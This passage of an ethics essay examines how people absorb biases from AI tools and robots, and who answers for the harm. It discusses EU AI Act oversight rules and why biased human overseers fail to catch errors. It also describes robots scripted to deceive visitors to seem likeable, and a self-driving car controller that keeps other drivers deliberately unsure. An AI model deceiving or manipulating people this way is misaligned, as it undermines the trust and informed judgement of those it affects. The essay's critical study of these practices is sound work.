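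This argument defends the novice well, but it's a poor defence of a company that knows which cases its machine gets wrong and doesn't tell her. It also fails when the machine performs worse than its users, as it did in the experiments with the made-up disease. A trainee usually has several supervisors, whose different quirks partly cancel out, whereas thousands of trainees may use the same machine and pick up the same bias.

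Consent can be valid without covering each moment of influence, just as a patient can agree to an operation without following every step. A hospital could tell its staff that using a tool for months may change how they read scans, in which direction, and how it plans to check for the change. Their consent would mean less if refusing the tool meant losing their jobs, or if the change remained after they stopped using it.

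We could also ask whether a user would object if she learned how the agent had changed her. A doctor would be pleased to learn that a tool had taught her to spot early tumours, but most hiring managers would be dismayed to learn that one had taught them to rate women lower. This test is less useful for opinions. Someone whose view of the death penalty has changed may be content with her new view because the assistant also changed the standards by which she judges it.

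### People who never met the machine

Even full consent from users wouldn't settle whether the exposure is ethical, because others may bear the harm. Howard and Borenstein (2017), in *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations*, imagine a police robot that can't watch everyone in a crowd with equal care. Its developers might have it choose whom to watch by profiling people, as some human officers do. An officer who patrolled beside this robot for a year might learn to watch the same people and keep doing so when the robot was away for repairs, leaving those people with no biased robot to complain about.

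But officers, doctors and employers were biased before they had machines. Howard and Borenstein quote the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, who thinks careful design can make computers fairer than typical human decision-makers even when the training data are biased. If she is right, people might learn to be fairer from a machine.

People who learn from a biased program could well make fewer errors in total, but it also matters whether those errors keep falling on the same people. Suppose employers wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants, each for unrelated reasons. A qualified person who applies to five of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five ($0.1^5$). Now suppose the employers all learn from the same program to reject qualified people who once took a long break from work, who make up 5 percent of qualified applicants, and make no other mistakes. There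 are half as many wrongful rejections, but one qualified applicant in 20 can't get a job from any of these employers.

Users can also take risks that affect other people. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard define overtrust of robots as underestimating the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both. They describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 percent of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen participants suspected that it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in.

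Most of the people they put at risk were presumably inside and had no say. Someone who judges such a risk correctly but cares less about it because it falls on others isn't overtrusting the robot by this definition, though she may still be doing wrong.

No one yet knows how much harm carry-over does to third parties. The experiments on it used imaginary patients, and the nurse who learned to predict her hospital's model is a single case.

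### Who answers for an absorbed bias

Suppose a hospital replaces a faulty diagnostic tool after two years, but one of its doctors keeps missing the same kinds of growths that the tool missed. The seller can point out that its tool played no part in her latest decision. The hospital withdrew the tool as soon as it knew of the fault. The doctor did her best and did not know that her judgement had changed. All three have reasonable excuses, but these do not help the patient whose growth was missed.

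Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with implicit bias, meaning prejudice that people aren't conscious of. Howard and Borenstein cite Holroyd's argument that people are morally responsible for such a bias to the extent that it influences their judgement or behaviour. They apply this to roboticists, who may be unable to change their attitudes but can be held accountable for the effects of building them into a robot.

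By the same reasoning, the doctor would answer for the growths she misses. That seems harsh if nobody warned her. I think we should separate blame from the duty to put things right. Her duty to check her own judgement starts when she has a reason to doubt it. The seller and the hospital have that duty earlier because, unlike her, they can compare many users.

They could also estimate how much of the harm the tool caused. If former users make an error at rate $r_1$ and comparable people who never had the tool make it at rate $r_0$, the share of former users' errors due to the tool is

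$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$

Epidemiologists use this fraction for exposures such as tobacco smoke. For the medical students tested by Vicente and colleagues, who made the AI's error 26 percent of the time compared with 1 percent for the others, it is 96 percent. For the second online experiment by Vicente and Matute, with 18 and 5 percent, it is 72 percent. The formula assumes that the tool didn't also prevent some errors of the same kind. A fund could compensate patients on this basis without establishing the cause of any particular mistake. But this requires knowing $r_0$, and there may be nobody left to measure it on in a hospital where everyone has used the tool.

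### What European law requires

Legislators have mostly relied on human oversight to catch a machine's errors. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias.

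These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Mondaq reports that an amendment in July postponed them. Under the amended Article 113, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and, as far as they know, the first mentioned in any EU law. The Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to be aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this duty should fall on the provider, because automation bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and on how the workplace is organized, which the provider doesn't control.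 The organization that uses the system has to choose competent overseers, but the duty to enable awareness doesn't apply to it.

Breaches would also be hard to prove. To show that an overseer was biased, a court may need to know what an unbiased one would have decided, and many of these decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

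That research gives little reason to think awareness is enough, since general warnings reduced carry-over only somewhat, if at all. The Act also describes automation bias only as automatic reliance or over-reliance on a system's output. This leaves out people who have absorbed the system's bias, because they may reach its answer before they see its output. The requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations could do more good if companies take it to mean telling overseers which cases the system gets wrong.

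### Whether a biased overseer can be a safeguard

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. Training people and explaining the algorithm to them don't eliminate automation bias. The policies can also do harm, because an official who nominally checks each decision makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green cites an arrest in Detroit after which frontline staff took the blame.

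In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). In this experiment, the choice of AI affected fairness more than human oversight did.

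Oversight does sometimes work. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania caught many scores that were too low, and an article in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But the article also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It calls for the AI Act to require tests of whether oversight works.

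None of this tells us how well people oversee a machine once they have absorbed its bias, but we can work out why it should matter. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. (National or EU law can waive this for policing and border control, among other uses.) If each checker wrongly accepts a share $m$ of false matches, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

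$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$

With $m = 0.2$, 4 percent of false matches get past both checkers if their mistakes are independent, and 12 percent do if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. If both have learned to accept exactly the same false matches, the figure is 20 percent, because the second checker catches nothing the first missed. Two people who have used the same system for years are more likely to share its mistakes than two who haven't. An agency could therefore gain more from one checker who has never used the system than from adding a third who has.

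Green proposes moving the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to test beforehand whether people can oversee an algorithm, and keep monitoring it afterwards. This would slow the adoption of good tools along with bad ones. The initial test also wouldn't be enough to guard against absorbed bias, because overseers who pass it in their first week may fail a year later.

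### Giving a robot flaws to make it likeable

Some influence on users is deliberate. Biswas and Murray made robots forgetful or boastful so that people would like them, which meant having the robots tell visitors things the researchers knew were false.

Designers who choose a flaw for its effect on users are more responsible for that effect than designers who overlooked one. This is true even though people embed bias in social robots whether they know it or not, as Seaborn (2024) writes in *Bots against Bias*. A deliberate flaw may still be harmless fun. Audiences enjoy a forgetful character in a play without feeling cheated, and nobody lost anything in a ten-minute chat with a robot head.

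The comparison with a play also fails if users don't know that the forgetting is scripted. In the evacuation experiments, most participants later said that they had followed the robot because it seemed to know more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. People with that belief don't expect a robot to mislead them on purpose. Designers could tell users that the forgetting is scripted and see whether they still like the robot, which would show whether their affection depended on the deception.

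Affection for a robot may become dangerous when the robot has a serious job. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard advise designers, at least in some cases, to avoid features that encourage people to see robots as human, because these create a false sense of familiarity. Wacquez and colleagues quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that truly trusting someone means giving up the right to judge in which respects they can be trusted. Someone who trusted a medication robot in this way would stop checking its doses. To keep her trust calibrated, she would have to continue checking them, though she could still be fond of the robot.

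Wacquez and colleagues describe betrayal as requiring both self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot has neither, but a company can have both, and it may gain when people become attached to its robot.

### A car that keeps drivers guessing

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for self-driving cars that plans its behaviour around what other drivers will come to believe. It aims to solve a real problem. If a car always gives way when it needs to merge, people who meet it every day learn to block it.

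The controller estimates $\phi$, how strongly the other driver believes that the car will yield, from 0 to 1. It also computes $H$, the driver's uncertainty, which is 1 when $\phi$ is one half and 0 when the driver is sure either way. In its influence mode, it prefers manoeuvres that keep this cost low:

$0.8(1-H)^2 + 0.2\phi^2$

The cost is lowest, at about 0.03, when $\phi$ is about one third, meaning the driver leans toward thinking the car won't yield but isn't sure. It rises to 0.59 when he is almost sure that the car will yield ($\phi = 0.95$) and to 0.41 when he is almost sure that it won't ($\phi = 0.05$). The aim is therefore to keep him unsure. A second mode instead makes the car predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches to the influence mode when fewer than 60 percent of the last five merges have succeeded, or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

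Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 20 merges in a row with each version of the car. They increasingly took advantage of the predictable car, but the adaptive car limited this about as well as the car that always used influence. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the adaptive car and 2 for the car that always used influence. Median comfort was 5, 4 and 2, respectively. The adaptive car's trust score is below the middle of the scale, so although the paper presents this car as a way to preserve trust, it does that only in comparison with the car that always used influence.

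Is this wrong? Human drivers bluff too, by edging forward as if they won't stop. A driver has no right to block a car every morning just because it will yield, and the car's passengers also want to get to work.

The bluff troubles me because it seems to work partly by making people think the car is more dangerous than it is. The controller rules out any path whose estimated risk is too high, whichever mode it is in. If those estimates are good, the car stays within the same safety limit throughout, yet people trusted it less to behave safely when it used influence. A driver who knew about the limit could hold his lane every time, so the method works only if he doesn't know about it, or at least isn't sure. He also can't avoid sharing the road with the car, unlike someone who can stop visiting an annoying robot.

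A firm but predictable car would be a more honest alternative. Mun and colleagues tried something like it on simulated drivers, who gained as much ground against it as against the accommodating car. But they had programmed these drivers to turn cautious when uncertain and aggressive after being sure for a while, so the result largely follows from the programming. The firm, predictable car wasn't among the three that real people drove against, and it should be tested with them before anyone decides that cars must be unpredictable.

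The paper notes that the experiment followed an ethics board's rules, but it doesn't discuss what drivers on a real road should be told. It also leaves open whether people who learn to give way to this car would start giving way to others.

### What designers and employers owe users

Disclosure is the least demanding duty. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard want people to become familiar with the ways a robot may fail, and suggest that a car could warn its driver of growing uncertainty before a difficult left turn. But to name the hard cases, the company first has to find them, and then admit them where competitors and lawyers can see. Users who are warned may also start ignoring good advice along with the bad, and the company can use the warning to blame them when something goes wrong.

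They also suggest that robots model what users feel and attend to, so that a car can detect when its driver has stopped watching the road. This could prevent accidents, but a machine that tracks people's attention or beliefs to protect them can also use that information to influence them, as the merging car does. Users can't see how the machine uses the information, so someone outside the company would need to inspect it.

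Telling users afterward what the right answer was would help them more than a warning, but finding it out can be expensive or unethical. An employer can learn whether a program wrongly rejects good applicants only by hiring some of the people it rejects. A doctor checking whether a scan was really clear may have to order an invasive test that the patient probably doesn't need.

Regular work without the machine can protect skills and show whether a bias has carried over, but it can put real patients at risk. Less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found polyps in about 8 more patients per hundred when they had the AI, so practising without it could mean missing polyps in that many patients. Practising on recordings with known results avoids this risk. Half a day a month would take about one working hour in forty, which seems reasonable for a job where mistakes can kill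 people.

Employers could audit their staff as well as the machine. Howard and Borenstein propose a "litmus test" for robots, which checks whether a decision changes when only the person's race changes. They also suggest comparing a medical robot's decisions across patients of different races or genders. The same tests would work on people who have used a biased tool, if they take the tests without the tool.

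The audit would have to be fairly large. If the noise and the bias were as large as in the moving-dots experiment (15 and 2 points), the audit would need 225 judgements to reduce the uncertainty of the average to one point. Forty-five employees could supply five each. That would be enough to tell whether the staff lean one way as a group, but not to learn much about any one employee. This is probably for the best, because people who expect punishment for a bias their employer's tool gave them will try to hide it.

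None of these duties gives third parties a say. Howard and Borenstein think a city should ask for proof that citizens took part in designing a police robot before buying it. Citizens can't foresee every bias, but they can at least ask what officers will learn from the robot.

It's hard to say which of these duties are worth imposing. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues observe in *Overtrusting robots* that little research exists on what happens when people trust robots too much. I would start with practice on recorded cases, because it also provides feedback and the data for an audit.

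### What experimenters owe participants

Researchers who study biased agents also expose people to them. They usually can't describe the bias beforehand without spoiling the experiment, so participants agree to take part without knowing what bias they might adopt.

The exposure is often trivial. People who learned to misdiagnose a made-up disease will never meet a patient who has it. The pictures of financial managers involved a real stereotype, but participants saw them for two and a half minutes in total and probably see similar pictures every week. This defence of exposing participants to bias gets weaker as experiments become longer and more realistic, as the field needs them to.

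Researchers normally explain the deception at the end of a study. That may not be enough, because telling people about a writing assistant's bias right after they used it didn't undo the shift in their opinions. For tasks with a right answer, participants could practise with feedback until they did as well as people who never used the biased system. This would take a few extra minutes, but it would erase the effect a researcher might want to measure a month later.

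Leaving people biased for a month seems acceptable if the bias concerns moving dots. It's much harder to justify if the participants are recruiters or doctors who will go back to work the next day. Researchers could instead follow staff whose employer is introducing a tool anyway, which adds no exposure. If the researchers found halfway through that the staff had begun to mark down one group of applicants, they should tell the employer at once, even if that ruined the study.
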